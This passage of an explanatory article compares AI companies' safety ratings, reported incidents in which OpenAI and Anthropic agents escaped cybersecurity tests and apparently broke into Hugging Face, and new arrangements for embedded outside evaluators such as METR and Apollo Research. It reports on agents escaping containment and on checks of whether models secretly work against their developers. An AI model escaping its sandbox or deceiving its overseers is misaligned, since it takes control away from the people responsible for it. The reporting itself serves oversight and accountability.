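OpenAI and Anthropic may also have given their agents more opportunities to escape. Their incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have published no results from tests of hacking. If those three companies rarely run such tests, their agents have fewer chances to escape from one. Running these tests improves a company's Risk Assessment grade, but it can also cause accidents that damage the company's reputation.

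This doesn't excuse the leaders, because a laboratory that tests dangerous viruses needs better seals than one that doesn't, and people have long known how to isolate a computer from the internet. Complete isolation isn't always possible, since realistic tests may require some connections to other systems. Still, at least part of the failure seems to be that the highest-rated companies didn't use a known safety measure. None of the Index's 37 indicators is specifically about isolating tests. The closest covers how companies monitor and control models they use internally.

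Differences in disclosure also make companies harder to compare. A company may never notice a break-in by its agents if it doesn't monitor them, or it may notice and not disclose it. Even OpenAI's disclosure wasn't entirely voluntary. According to OpenAI's August incident report, Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

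To compare companies fairly, we would need an outsider to count how often their agents break out in similar tests, with models of similar ability. Nobody has published such figures, so we can't tell from the incidents whether Anthropic is safer than Mistral. The incidents do show that a company with one of the best ratings can still lose control of its agents during a test.

They also give some support to the view that even the leaders lack adequate methods. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, admitted that good ways to understand and oversee many agents working together are lacking. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that his team had so much material to read that it had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt found that these agents often left out key details,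 made mistakes or were overconfident.

Reviewers for the next edition of the Index will have to decide how to score these incidents. If they take off points for every incident a company discloses, they will reward companies for hiding incidents. They could reduce this problem by giving more weight to how quickly and fully a company reported an incident and what it changed afterwards.

### Looking inside the companies

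Outsiders could settle some of these questions by watching what companies do, for example through the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Governments can also test models themselves, but this gives them only a partial view.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tested the abilities and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 in hacking, biology and chemistry, and the British AI Security Institute did similar work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). OpenAI gave at least one outside tester a version of the model without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, but no tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but not whether managers ignored a warning or staff skipped a step in the company's safety framework.

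In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, with roughly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (under its new name, SpaceXAI) and NVIDIA signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't require companies to give evaluators the access an employee has.

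#### Evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. As Tom's Guide points out, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even if Accenture is honest, it could have a reason to avoid upsetting a partner.

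The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit, is closer to what Amodei proposed. Abdullahi (2026) reported it on 16 October in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

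METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. But SecureBio, which does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports and that its practice was to redact confidential information.

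METR's investigation of Anthropic, which began before the embedding pledge, is an example of what greater access can achieve. Over 11 weeks, METR used internal data and staff interviews to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

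In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A rater who reads only a company's framework can check whether it includes such a threshold, but not whether the company's latest internal model has crossed it.

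The public still has to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a reasonable concern, but it means readers now depend on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. METR has less reason to flatter the company because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

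#### Evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can talk to |
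| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

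These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed.

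OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Apollo is better protected than the list of limits suggests. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding just because the finding makes OpenAI look bad. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

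In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi raises a bigger problem, which is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will examine some of the company's claims about its models, which is useful. But they could find that the models behave well and still not know whether OpenAI would delay a launch when its framework required it to.

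How long investigators have may matter as much as what they can access. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones. Apollo's four months should allow a much more thorough investigation if its staff can see the records they need.

#### Who has no evaluators

The companies that have opened up the most to outside assessment already have high ratings. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not with any of the five lowest-rated companies in the Index. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* records that in June 2025 it tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. Evaluators can do this when a model's weights are public, but such tests can't show how the company makes decisions.

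Evaluators will probably find more problems at Anthropic and OpenAI simply because they have more access there. A fair comparison with Mistral or DeepSeek would require similar access to those companies, and neither has even answered the Future of Life Institute's survey.
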